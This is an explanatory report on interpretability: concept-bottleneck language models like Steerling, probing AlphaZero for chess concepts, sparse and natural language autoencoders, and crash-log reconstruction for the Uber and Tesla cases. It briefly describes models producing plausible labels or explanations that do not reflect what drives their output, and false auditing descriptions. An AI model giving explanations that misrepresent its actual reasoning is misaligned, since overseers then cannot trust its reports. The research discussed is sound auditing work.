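L_LM is the error in restoring hidden tokens, which teaches the model to write. L_concept is the error in detecting listed terms. The annotator labelled whole chunks, whereas the model detects terms token by token, so the program combines the model's numbers for the hidden tokens in a chunk:

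P(term is in the chunk) = 1 − Π(1 − k_t)

If the model gives a term 0.5 at one token, 0.4 at another and 0 elsewhere, the result is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. The model determines where in the chunk the term applies.

L_rec trains the unlabelled terms to reproduce what is left of the hidden state after subtracting the correct listed terms. This keeps the residual small. L_indep penalises correlation between the listed and unlabelled parts so that they don't encode the same thing. Training also deletes some of the residual at random, which discourages the model from relying on it.

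To further limit leakage, the program replaced the model's detected terms with the annotator's labels before the output step, every time at first and half the time later. This resembles the independent training that Koh and colleagues used on knee X-rays for the same purpose. In a trial with a smaller model, the team reduced the share of replacements to zero instead of half. The model wrote just as well, but the match between its terms and their names stalled at about 2.6 on a five-point scale, when it would otherwise have reached 3.7.

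### How much the terms carry

Madsen and colleagues measure the share of a score that comes from terms as

(|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y|) / (|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y| + |ε·W_y|)

For "antibiotics" in the example, this is (4.0 + 1.2) / 6.0, or 87%. The team measured Steerling after the main training, after a shorter second stage that corrected some weaknesses, and after a final stage that taught it to follow instructions.

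| Measure | Main training | Second stage | Instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share from listed and unlabelled terms together | 85.1% | 87.6% | 89.3% |
| Share from the residual | 14.9% | 12.4% | 10.7% |
| Match between a term's top tokens and its name (1 to 5) | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |
| Overlap between known and unlabelled parts (lower is better) | 1.91 | 1.55 | 2.86 |

The share in the first row combines listed and unlabelled terms, so it doesn't show how much the listed terms contribute. L_rec trains the unlabelled terms to copy whatever the listed ones miss, so a good copy would produce a high share even if the listed terms contributed almost nothing. Madsen and colleagues give no separate figure for the listed terms, the only ones with meanings fixed in advance.

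The formula can also hide cancellation. If the known part adds 3 points to a score, the unlabelled part subtracts 3, and the residual adds 1, the terms get credit for 6/7, or 86%, even though the final score is 1, the same as the residual alone would have given.

A more direct check is to delete the residual. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that this had only a small effect on several benchmarks, which is good evidence that the finished model doesn't store much information in the residual. Deleting the unlabelled terms as well would show how well the model performs with only the listed ones.

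After training, people have to work out what the unlabelled terms mean. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) gives examples including British spelling, the word "you" in six languages, and broken Unicode (garbled text). Someone reading an attribution could use these names, but they are interpretations of what the model learned and are not based on annotated examples.

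Guide Labs reports that Steerling detects listed terms with an AUC of 96.2%, which means that a chunk containing a term gets a higher score for it than a chunk without it about 96% of the time. But most terms are rare, so false alarms can still far outnumber correct detections. A detector with about this AUC might catch 80% of the chunks that contain a term and wrongly flag 5% of the others. If one chunk in 4,000 contains the term, the detector would raise about 250 false alarms for every correct detection.

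The term-detection error, L_concept, is 0.002. A model that gave all 33,732 terms the same probability, 8 in 33,732, regardless of the text would also score about 0.002, because the annotator assigned only about eight terms to each chunk when the team tested it.

### What the terms cost

To measure how much the bottleneck reduces performance, Madsen and colleagues trained ordinary and bottleneck versions of the same networks at sizes from about 10 million parameters (adjustable numbers) upwards. The bottleneck versions were slightly worse for the same amount of computing, and the gap did not widen as the models grew. The share of parameters added to handle terms falls with size, from 89% of the smallest model to 4% of Steerling, and would be less than 1% of the largest models in use.

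All four interpretability measures (the share carried by terms, the terms' match with their names, the overlap between the known and unlabelled parts, and the detection error) also improved in test runs as the team used more computing. This is encouraging, because a larger network might have found more ways around the terms. But the largest test run used about 1/250 of Steerling's computing, and the measures did not improve steadily during Steerling's own training. Overlap rose sharply in the last third of the main run, fell in the second stage, and nearly doubled during instruction training.

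At full size, Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, compared with 48.2% for LLaMA2 7B, 60.0% for LLaMA3 8B and 67.3% for OLMo 2 7B. Those three models all used at least twice as much computing. After instruction training, Steerling averaged 33.6% on a different set of six benchmarks, while LLaMA3 8B averaged 55.4%.

These gaps don't measure the effect of the terms alone, because the team also hid too many tokens late in the main run and included too little mathematics and code. Correcting these problems in the second stage raised Steerling's score on school mathematics problems from 14.0% to 44.4%.

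### Tracing an output to the prompt and the training data

Steerling also includes a method, integrated gradients, for estimating how much each token of the prompt affected the output. The method compares the token with a blank. This comparison works better for Steerling than for most language models, because Steerling was trained on many blanks and learned to treat them as missing information. The method changes the numbers representing the token from those of the blank to their actual values in small steps, and adds up the effect on the output score. Madsen and colleagues write that the model was trained on the states along this path, but it was trained only on the two ends, because a token partway between a blank and a word never occurs in real text.

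Ismail and colleagues apply the same method to the strength of a term. An investigator could then follow a chain from "doctor" in the prompt to "bacterial infection" to "antibiotics", estimating the first link and calculating the second exactly.

The system searches all 11 billion chunks of training data for those most similar to a passage that Steerling wrote. Guide Labs's February release says the model can trace its output to the training data that "drove the output". Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs claim only that the chunks are similar, and state that they don't estimate what would have happened without a given chunk.

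The examples in Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) support the more modest claim. When Steerling wrote that Barack Obama was the 44th president, the search returned pages about Abraham Lincoln. For the start of a proof that the square root of 2 is irrational, the results included a post called "Changing culture through language". These chunks probably didn't cause the sentences, but such a search could help someone find a copied passage or a dubious source.

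The search doesn't fully meet the team's own standard either. Madsen and colleagues say similarity should reflect how the model itself represents the text, but the index contains numbers from the annotator's network. A small additional network therefore has to translate Steerling's hidden states before the search can begin.

### Exact arithmetic and faithful explanations

Madsen and colleagues call a term attribution faithful if it predicts how a score changes when somebody edits a term. Steerling's attributions perfectly predict the effect of edits at the final step, but so would attributions for any list of terms. The residual is whatever the other two parts leave out, so the three parts always add up to the original hidden state. If a designer replaced all the listed terms with random directions and strengths, the contributions would still sum exactly to the score.

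The split isn't unique either. The model has 33,732 listed directions in a space of only 4,096 dimensions, so many combinations of terms can produce the same known part. Training favours one combination, and how credible it is depends on how well the model learned the labels.

When probing a decision, an investigator must also hold the residual at its recorded value. In the "antibiotics" example, setting "bacterial infection" to 0 lowered the score by 3.6. If the software then recalculated the residual from the original hidden state, the residual would grow by 3.6 and cancel the edit. The earlier version that Ismail and colleagues described had no residual, so this problem didn't arise. Madsen and colleagues tried a smaller model without one, but accuracy on one benchmark fell from about 36% to 31%, and they kept the residual.

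Counterfactual faithfulness, the Harvard group's test, is harder to pass because it changes the input. If the prompt had said "teacher" instead of "doctor", all 32 layers would have computed something different, so one can't predict the result from the recorded contributions. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this limit and don't claim that people can understand the whole model.

More generally, a model trained to look interpretable may learn to produce the right labels while something else determines what it writes, like the bird model that listed terms beside a species without using them. Leakage is a milder version of this problem. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" term that also carries information about gender.

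Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* argues, by contrast, that a probe fitted after training may detect information the model never uses, whereas Steerling's terms are part of the sum that produces the score. This is an advantage, but a term in the sum may still have little effect on the score or a name that doesn't match its meaning.

The best evidence against the worry is the match between terms and tokens. Nothing in the main training directly rewarded the "academic publishing" term for favouring words such as "paperback", and yet the average match reached 3.73 out of 5. That suggests that the listed terms usually push the output in the direction their names imply. (Mistral was again the judge.)

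### Suppressing and strengthening terms

If terms drive the output, changing them should change what the model writes. To suppress a term, the software pushes the hidden state away from the term's direction and lowers the scores of tokens that the term makes more likely. The team found that the software had to leave the scores of all other tokens unchanged. Simply subtracting the publishing term raised the scores of unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints", because the term had been lowering them.

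Strengthening a term worked poorly at first. After the main training, the team added the directions of 72 random terms to the hidden state and had a language model rate the results from 0 to 2. For about a third of the terms, the rating model did not detect the addition at any strength. Where the method worked, it often damaged the writing.

| Method | Term present | Quality of writing | Combined |
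|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Describing the term in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Adding the term's direction | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Adding the direction, after the second stage | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

The team thought the problem was that the model had never seen such additions in training, so in the second stage they trained it to detect an added term and write words that express it. This raised the combined score to the level that a description in the prompt had reached before that stage. It also made the experiment weaker evidence of faithfulness, because a model that has learned to respond to added terms may not rely on the same terms when nobody adds them.

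Guide Labs tested Steerling on prompts about weapons, self-harm and similar subjects. The model gave harmful answers to 80% of them, and changing its terms cut this to 29%. This compares well with another model given extra training on 10,000 examples. But the 29% covers two techniques together. One suppresses the terms behind a harmful answer, and the other copies the whole pattern of terms from the sentence "I cannot help with that" and imposes it on the model. The second technique effectively forces a refusal, and would presumably do so on a harmless prompt too, so its success doesn't show that anyone had correctly identified why the model gave the harmful answer.

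In March 2026, the outside study *Interpretability without actionability* tried to correct errors by setting Steerling's terms to chosen values. It also tested other methods on an ordinary model, Qwen 2.5 7B. Its title states its conclusion, that such methods "cannot correct language model errors despite near-perfect internal representations".

This doesn't prove that Steerling's attributions are wrong, because an attribution can correctly explain an error without showing how to fix it. The study also describes all 33,732 terms as medical, though only 8% are, and the version of Steerling available at the time had not been trained to follow instructions. Still, correcting terms improved the knee model's grades, and nobody has yet shown a comparable benefit for Steerling.

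## AlphaZero: searching a trained model for terms nobody listed

The knee models and Steerling learned terms that their designers had listed before training. Doshi-Velez and colleagues warned that a term is harder to handle when it first comes up in a lawsuit after the decision. An investigator then has to search for it in a model that nobody trained to recognise it.

The chess program AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, is a demanding test of this because its makers gave it no human terms. It learned by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and became far stronger than any person. Its neural network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each move and a prediction of the result. A search program uses the network to explore possible continuations before choosing a move. If researchers can find "check" or "king safety" in the trained network, an investigator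 may be able to find a late term in other models too.

### Probing for chess concepts

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for such terms with linear probes. The network has 20 layers, each of which outputs 16,384 activations. A probe multiplies each activation in one layer by a weight and adds up the results:

g(z) = w·z + b

Here z is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. For yes-or-no terms such as "in check", a further step turns the sum into a probability. Training adjusts only w and b and leaves AlphaZero unchanged. It minimises

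average of (g(z) − c)² + λ Σ|wᵢ|

where c is the true value of the term. The second part pushes most of the weights to zero. A probe that could combine thousands of activations freely might work out the term by itself, which would reveal little about the network.

The researchers needed the true value of every term for every position. They computed these values with programs, which took much less work than annotating X-rays. Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, contains formulas that score features such as king safety and mobility, and the team wrote 116 more definitions, including one for a pinned pawn. They took positions from 100,000 archived human games, trained each probe on 50,000 to 100,000 positions, and tested it on 30,000 others.

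For terms with a numerical value, they measured accuracy as

r² = 1 − Σ(c − g)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

where c̄ is the average value of the term. A probe that always guesses the average scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1.

The board position already determines whether a king is in check, so the network can only make that information easier to read. McGrath and colleagues therefore ran the same probes on the raw board and on a network with random weights to see how much AlphaZero's training had contributed. An investigator looking for a proxy for age in a lending model needs the same comparison. If a probe can predict age just as well from an applicant's purchase history as from the model's activations, the result shows only that the data contain a proxy, which the model may or may not have learned.

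### What the probes found

Many human terms were readable, though most were hard to read until about step 32,000 of AlphaZero's million training steps. After that step, accuracy typically rose through the first ten layers and levelled off in later ones. For Stockfish's overall score of a position, r² was above 0.75 from the tenth layer onwards once AlphaZero had trained for 64,000 steps.

Probes could read some terms, such as Stockfish's measure of material imbalance, from the trained network's early layers but not from its last one. The longer preprint, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021), suggests that the network either discards such information after using it or encodes it in a form that a linear probe can't read. A few terms, many of them about pawns, were barely readable in any layer.

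A different kind of chess model shows a similar decline. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a transformer, the type of network behind language models, that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers but only 50–65% in deeper ones. An investigator who examines only the last layer could therefore wrongly conclude that a model never represented a term.

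A low score can also reflect a disagreement over what the term means. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where the probe for Stockfish's overall score made its largest errors. In all 12 of these where the probe rated White's chances higher than Stockfish did, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula leaves out such captures because its search handles them separately, but AlphaZero's network apparently accounts for them. In a lawsuit, the two sides could likewise get different answers by training probes on different definitions of "insufficient income".

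### A readable term may not be a used one

A probe shows that a term can be read from a model, but not that the model uses it. A hiring model might represent applicants' sex because it processes their first names, yet not use it to score them. The probe may also have detected something correlated with the term, such as years of experience instead of age.

McGrath and colleagues also fitted a formula that predicts AlphaZero's output, its evaluation of a position, from human terms alone. When they used only the difference in the number of each type of piece, the weights settled near the values that beginners learn, such as nine pawns for a queen. When they used broader terms, material mattered first, and king safety and mobility became important only after about 32,000 training steps. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author, found a similar order when he compared games between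 versions of AlphaZero before seeing these results. He concluded that it had learned the value of pieces by step 32,000 and improved in king safety after that. These findings make it more likely that the network uses the terms, but the formula is still a separate explanation fitted to the outputs, the kind that Rudin distrusts.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, propose a stricter check of whether a probe reads a term from the model or learns the task itself. For example, a probe might identify parts of speech with 97% accuracy. They then give each word a random label, so that "cat" might always count as a verb, and train the probe again. If it now reaches 92%, it can evidently memorise words, and its *selectivity*, the difference between the two accuracies, is only 5 points. When selectivity is low, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026)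 explains, one can't tell whether the probe found the term or exploited something irrelevant.

Control labels can also rule out a rival explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether transplanting a state from a language model's written-out reasoning will help the model solve a task. States from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only where a state came from. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among states from the same place. All 50 probes at the main layers did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

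None of this shows that the term affects the output. Been Kim and colleagues proposed a way to measure that in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). An analyst collects examples of a term, such as photos of striped objects, along with random photos, and trains a linear classifier to separate their activations at one layer. The direction at right angles to the boundary between the two groups, pointing towards the examples, is the *concept activation vector*, v. The sensitivity of the output to the term is

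S = ∇h(z)·v

Here h is the part of the network that turns the layer's activations z into the output score, and ∇h(z) lists how fast the score changes as each activation increases.

The method also works for terms that weren't part of training. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example of asking whether the concept "woman" matters when a model labels someone in a photo a doctor. Suppose the layer has two activations, v is (0.6, 0.8) and the gradient for one photo is (1, −2). Then S = 0.6 − 1.6 = −1, so moving the activations by 0.1 towards "woman" lowers the "doctor" score by about 0.1. Kim and colleagues repeat this for many photos of a class and report the share with a positive S. If S is positive for only 10 of 100 photos of doctors, the model generally treats "woman" as evidence against "doctor". They also compare the result with those for vectors made from random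 photos, since any direction will have some effect.

A further test is to delete the term. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed grammatical properties from the activations of BERT, an early language model, and measured how much worse it became at predicting words. To remove a direction v of length 1, one computes

z′ = z − (z·v)v

With the same v and activations z = (3, 1), z·v is 2.6. Removing the component along v leaves z′ = (1.44, −1.08), and a probe along v now gives exactly 0. A program repeats this, training a new probe and removing its direction each time, until no linear probe can detect the property. Elazar and colleagues found that a probe's accuracy on a property was not correlated with how much the model's performance depended on that property. Probe accuracy alone is therefore poor evidence that a lender's model used age.

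Terms can overlap, so changing the board to alter one may also alter others. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen that is shielding its king. Removing the queen means the opponent can no longer capture it, but also exposes the king to check. Altering the network's activations directly avoids changing the board, but it may put the network into a state that no real position produces. Changing the input is still the better test when an investigator can change one term without affecting the others, as with the income on a loan form.

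### Concepts that grandmasters did not know

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched for terms that people did not already have, which McGrath and colleagues could not do. Like Kim and colleagues, Schut's team treated a concept as a direction in the activations, but they had no labelled examples to start from.

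They used AlphaZero's own choices instead. In a given position, its search prefers one sequence of moves to others. If a concept explains the preference, it should be more strongly present along the preferred sequence than along a rejected one. The researchers therefore looked for the vector v that minimises Σ|vᵢ| while satisfying

v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ at every step t

where z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations after t moves of the preferred and rejected sequences. (A vector of zeros would satisfy this, so in practice the difference must exceed some margin.) They reversed the inequality for plans that work by avoiding something, such as losing a piece. To find advanced ideas, they used positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed on the best move.

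This produced many vectors, most of them useless, so the researchers first checked whether the concept each vector represented could be taught to another network. For each vector, they collected positions that fit it and chose as the student an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on the best move in fewer than 20% of them. They trained the student on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. This filter eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. The researchers then kept only concepts that were easier to build from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games. This eliminated 27.1% of the remainder, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

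Four grandmasters, all of whom had held world championship titles, then tried to learn the surviving concepts without being told what they were. Each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
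| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they improved from 25% correct to 47%. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. In one puzzle, a grandmaster chose the natural developing move, bishop to e3. AlphaZero first played the bishop to g5, which provoked a pawn move that weakened the black king, and then retreated to e3. The weakness made a later queen sacrifice work.

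The result is encouraging, but the experiment had no comparison group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may simply have learned to expect strange moves. The experiment also counted a move as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's choice, so a player could score better by imitating its style.

Even if the grandmasters did learn the concepts, nobody could state them precisely. Schut and colleagues describe one as using tactical threats against the opponent's weaknesses for strategy and defence, but warn that this description may be incomplete. Chess players can learn a concept from example puzzles, but a lender can't explain a refusal to an applicant that way. The method is more useful for legal explanations when the terms are already known. In an earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*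 (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), the researchers found vectors for known concepts from as few as ten examples. They also amplified a vector inside the network to test whether it affected play.

### Language models: features first, names later

Researchers have also tried to find a language model's terms without choosing them in advance. Their main tool has been the *sparse autoencoder*, a small network trained on the activations of a finished model. It rewrites a list of activations h as a longer list of features f, and then rebuilds h from them:

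f = ReLU(Wₑh + bₑ)

ĥ = W_d f + b_d

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. Training sets the weights W and constants b to minimise ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σfᵢ. The first part penalises differences between h and ĥ, and the second keeps most features at 0. A model with 4,096 activations per layer might get 65,000 features, of which perhaps 50 are active at a given token.

The features start out as unnamed numbers, unlike Steerling's listed terms, which were named in advance. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes, a person or another model looks at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and names what those inputs have in common. *INTERPRETO* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025), a software library for this work, adds a final step that estimates how much each feature affects the output.

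An investigator with a late term can search the named features for it, but there may be no matching feature, or several that each capture part of it. Two comparisons in 2025 suggested that labelled examples work better. AxBench, a benchmark by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, tested methods for detecting terms in language models and for using those terms to steer the models' output. Simple methods based on labelled examples did best at detection, and sparse autoencoders were not competitive. For steering, prompting and further training often outperformed methods that work on a model's internals, as Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) note in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*.

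The other comparison, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* by Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and colleagues, tested probes in cases where ready-made features should help most, such as when labelled examples are scarce or some labels are wrong. Probes built on sparse-autoencoder features sometimes performed best on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary probes did not consistently improve results.

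Sparse autoencoders are still useful despite these results, because a linear probe can find only what somebody thought to label. The results suggest that an investigator could use their features to come up with possible terms, then train a probe on labelled examples to check them.

In 2026 a method appeared that skips the naming step. In a *natural language autoencoder*, developed by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic, one copy of the language model describes an activation in ordinary English, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) explains that the two copies train together to minimise

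average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

where V turns the activation into text and R turns the text back into an activation. The descriptions were informative on three of Anthropic's Claude models. However, they also contained checkably false claims about the text the model had been reading, and further training didn't reduce the rate of such claims.

The formula helps explain this because it rewards any description that lets the activation be rebuilt accurately, even a false one. The second copy could learn that a certain false phrase usually accompanies a certain activation, much as the final step of a bottleneck model can learn to use leaked information.

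Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested the method on questions an investigator might ask after the fact, such as whether a misleading hint influenced a model or whether it silently made something up. They improved the results by using activations from several layers and positions, and reduced false claims. Performance on every test rose early in training, but longer training made some auditing results worse.

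A description like this can suggest a term that nobody had considered, without any annotated examples. Because such descriptions can contain false claims, an investigator should then check the term by probing the decision rather than treat the description as evidence.

### What somebody must have stored

McGrath and colleagues could test the network for any term they chose because they could recompute its activations from an archive of games and copies of the network saved throughout training. To do the same for a past decision, an investigator needs the original input, the exact model and labelled examples of the new term.

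The record has to include the network's complete input. AlphaZero's network takes in the current position, the seven before it, castling rights and move counters, so rerunning it on the current position alone could produce different activations.

An investigator reconstructing a decision needs the same copy of the model that made it, because training another in the same way doesn't produce an identical model. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times and compared the probabilities the networks gave to moves in the Ruy Lopez, a chess opening. Two networks gave the Berlin defence a probability of about 90%, and the other two gave it less than 8%. To reconstruct AlphaZero's actual moves, the investigator would also need a record of the search, since the move the network rates most probable isn't always the one AlphaZero plays.

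The labelled examples can be collected after the model is trained, and from outside its training data. None of the positions that McGrath and colleagues labelled came from AlphaZero's own games. This partly answers the 2017 group's warning that nobody can identify proxies for age in a dataset that never recorded it. A lender could recruit volunteers who state their age, run their applications through the stored model, and train a probe on the activations, all without retraining the model. The volunteers would have to resemble the original applicants, and the lender would still have to show that the model used the information the probe found.

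Storing the activations is usually unnecessary. In a language model with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers that each output 4,096 two-byte numbers per token, the activations take up about 262 kilobytes per token (32 × 4,096 × 2 bytes), while the token itself takes up at most four bytes. The table shows the totals for a million decisions of 2,000 tokens each.

| Stored data | Size |
|---|---|
| Activations from all 32 layers | 524 terabytes |
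| Activations from one layer | 16 terabytes |
| The tokens | 8 gigabytes |
| One copy of the model | 16 gigabytes |

Storing the tokens and the model takes less than 1/20,000 of the space needed for all the activations. Storing one layer's activations also takes less space, but nobody knows which layer will be best for a term that hasn't come up yet, and AlphaZero's terms peaked at different layers.

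Recomputing activations also takes little computation. The model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, or about 32 trillion for a decision of 2,000 tokens. A chip that performs 200 trillion operations a second needs about a sixth of a second for one decision and about two days for all one million. Storing activations makes sense mainly for a few important decisions, or when the operator expects to lose access to the model, for instance because another company runs it and may withdraw it. Recomputed activations may differ slightly from the originals unless the operator has taken steps to make the replay exact.

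Testing a new term also requires access to the stored material. DeepMind's researchers had AlphaZero's weights, but McGrath and colleagues wrote that sharing them was technically infeasible, and Schut and colleagues withheld the program and its games as proprietary. An outsider who wanted to test AlphaZero for a different term would need DeepMind to run the test. A refused loan applicant would likewise depend on the lender, unless a court ordered the lender to give an expert access.

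## Two car crashes: reconstructing decisions from vehicle logs

McGrath and colleagues could re-examine AlphaZero because DeepMind had kept the model and they could rebuild its inputs. But after a car crash, the people trying to find out what happened are usually outsiders, such as a government investigator or a bereaved family. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the company gave investigators a detailed log, which they used to find a fault in the car's software. A Tesla that crashed in Florida in 2019 also kept a detailed log, but the victims' lawyers recovered it only five years later.

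### The last seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber had converted for self-driving tests hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated and published its reconstruction in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

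The car detected objects with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Its software then worked in steps:

- It put each object into one of four classes: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other".
- It gave most objects a goal based on their class. For example, it assumed that a vehicle in a traffic lane would drive along the lane.
- It predicted the object's path from this goal and from its tracking history, meaning the places where the car had already detected it.
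- If the predicted path crossed the car's own, it changed speed or steered away.

The classes are listed terms, like "bone spur" in the knee models, and the later steps depended on them. Uber gave the NTSB data from the whole 39-minute trip, along with a playback of what the sensors had detected. The table shows what the log recorded about the woman over time.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Class | Predicted path | Other events |
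|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None | Radar detects her |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Standing still | Lidar detects her |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still | |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the two | |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | |
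| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Steering around her no longer possible; one-second wait begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Wait ends; software plans a gentle slowdown and sounds an alert |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | | Operator takes the wheel |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

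### The fault in the software

Whenever the software reclassified the woman, it discarded her tracking history and treated her as a new object. Suppose a person is 18 feet from the car's lane and, a second later, 14 feet from it. Software can calculate from these two positions that the person is approaching at 4 feet a second and will reach the lane in 3.5 seconds. If it discards the earlier position, it can't calculate speed or direction, so it has no reason to predict any movement.

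When her classification briefly stayed the same, the software did use her tracking history, but it also assigned her the goal of a vehicle or a bicycle, so it predicted that she would travel along her lane, parallel to the car. It had no goal for a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber's operators had reported encountering such pedestrians and the company's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times.

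The log made this fault easy to trace because it records a prediction that she would stand still with every change of class except the last. Investigators also needed to know the rule that linked changes of class to predictions. Uber's staff could supply it, and the company's chief of staff for self-driving belonged to the technical group behind the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*. Uber has since changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes, and to allow for people crossing anywhere.

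The log also exposed a problem with the software's braking rules. The software could brake at no more than 7 metres per second squared, and could increase its braking by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second. If avoiding a collision required more than that, it waited one second in case of a false alarm, without alerting the operator. If a collision was still unavoidable after that second, it slowed the car gently and sounded an alert. It was not designed to brake hard just to make a crash less severe.

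The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of how much the wait raised the impact speed. If the software had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact and stayed within its braking limits, the car would have lost about ½ × 5 × 1.2² = 3.6 metres per second, or 8 mph. It would have hit her at about 35 mph instead of 39. Removing the wait alone would therefore have helped only a little. Uber removed it and also let the braking build up four times as fast.

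Other records contradicted the operator's account. She told investigators she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed no interaction in the last 19 minutes. Records from a video app showed that she had been streaming throughout the trip. A camera inside the car filmed her looking down from 6 seconds before impact until about 1 second before it. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor.

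### What the Tempe log could not settle

A short communication delay made it unclear whether the gentle slowdown began before the operator took the wheel. This uncertainty hardly matters, since it covers only a fifth of a second.

A more important gap is that the log records the classes but not the reasons for them. The NTSB writes in one place that the software never classified the woman as a pedestrian because she was not at a crosswalk. Elsewhere it describes how the software handled people away from crosswalks whom it had classified as pedestrians, and attributes the failure to the general difficulty of identifying objects. The investigators could follow each step from class to path to braking, but the step from sensor data to class was as hard to inspect as the spur detector in a knee model.

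Uber reran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. The newer version classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact, predicted that she would cross, and would have started braking more than 4 seconds before impact. This is good evidence that the changes as a whole worked, although Uber ran the test itself. The test doesn't show which change mattered, because the new version differed from the old one in several ways.

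An engineer would have to rerun the old software with only that rule changed to isolate the fault with tracking history. The log gives some reason to doubt that changing the rule would have been enough, because at 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact the software had a little history and still predicted that she would travel along the lane.

Volvo tested a different change by simulating the crash with the SUV's factory-fitted emergency braking system on. Uber had switched it off because the system's radar could interfere with Uber's own. In 20 simulations that varied the woman's speed and angle, the car avoided her 17 times and hit her at under 10 mph the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research in Britain got a similar result on a test track with a real car and a moving dummy.

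The NTSB does not assign blame, and federal law bars the use of its accident reports in lawsuits for damages over the accident. A family that sues has to obtain the records itself.

### The missing record in Key Largo

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through a junction at about 62 mph (Carrier Management, 2026). The car hit a parked Chevrolet, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the Chevrolet, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo (Michigan Public, *A lawsuit against Tesla and its driver-assistance technology goes to trial*, 2025).

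After a crash, a Tesla gathers data from its Autopilot computer into a single file the company calls a snapshot. Tesla can turn this into an "augmented video" showing what the car detected, how it processed that information and what it commanded. Angulo and the Benavides family wanted the snapshot for their suit against Tesla. The table draws on the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) and on a Washington Post article by Thadani and Siddiqui, *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*.

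| Date | What happened to the snapshot |
|---|---|
| April 2019 | The car uploads it to Tesla, receives confirmation and marks its own copy for deletion |
| About June 2019 | A police investigator takes the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician tells him the data is corrupted |
| May 2023 | The plaintiffs start asking for crash data; Tesla finds camera video and a diagnostic log, but no snapshot |
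| May 2024 | Tesla tells the court that it has no further log data |
| August 2024 | The plaintiffs get the computers from the Florida Highway Patrol |
| October 2024 | The plaintiffs' experts recover the snapshot, and evidence that Tesla had received it |

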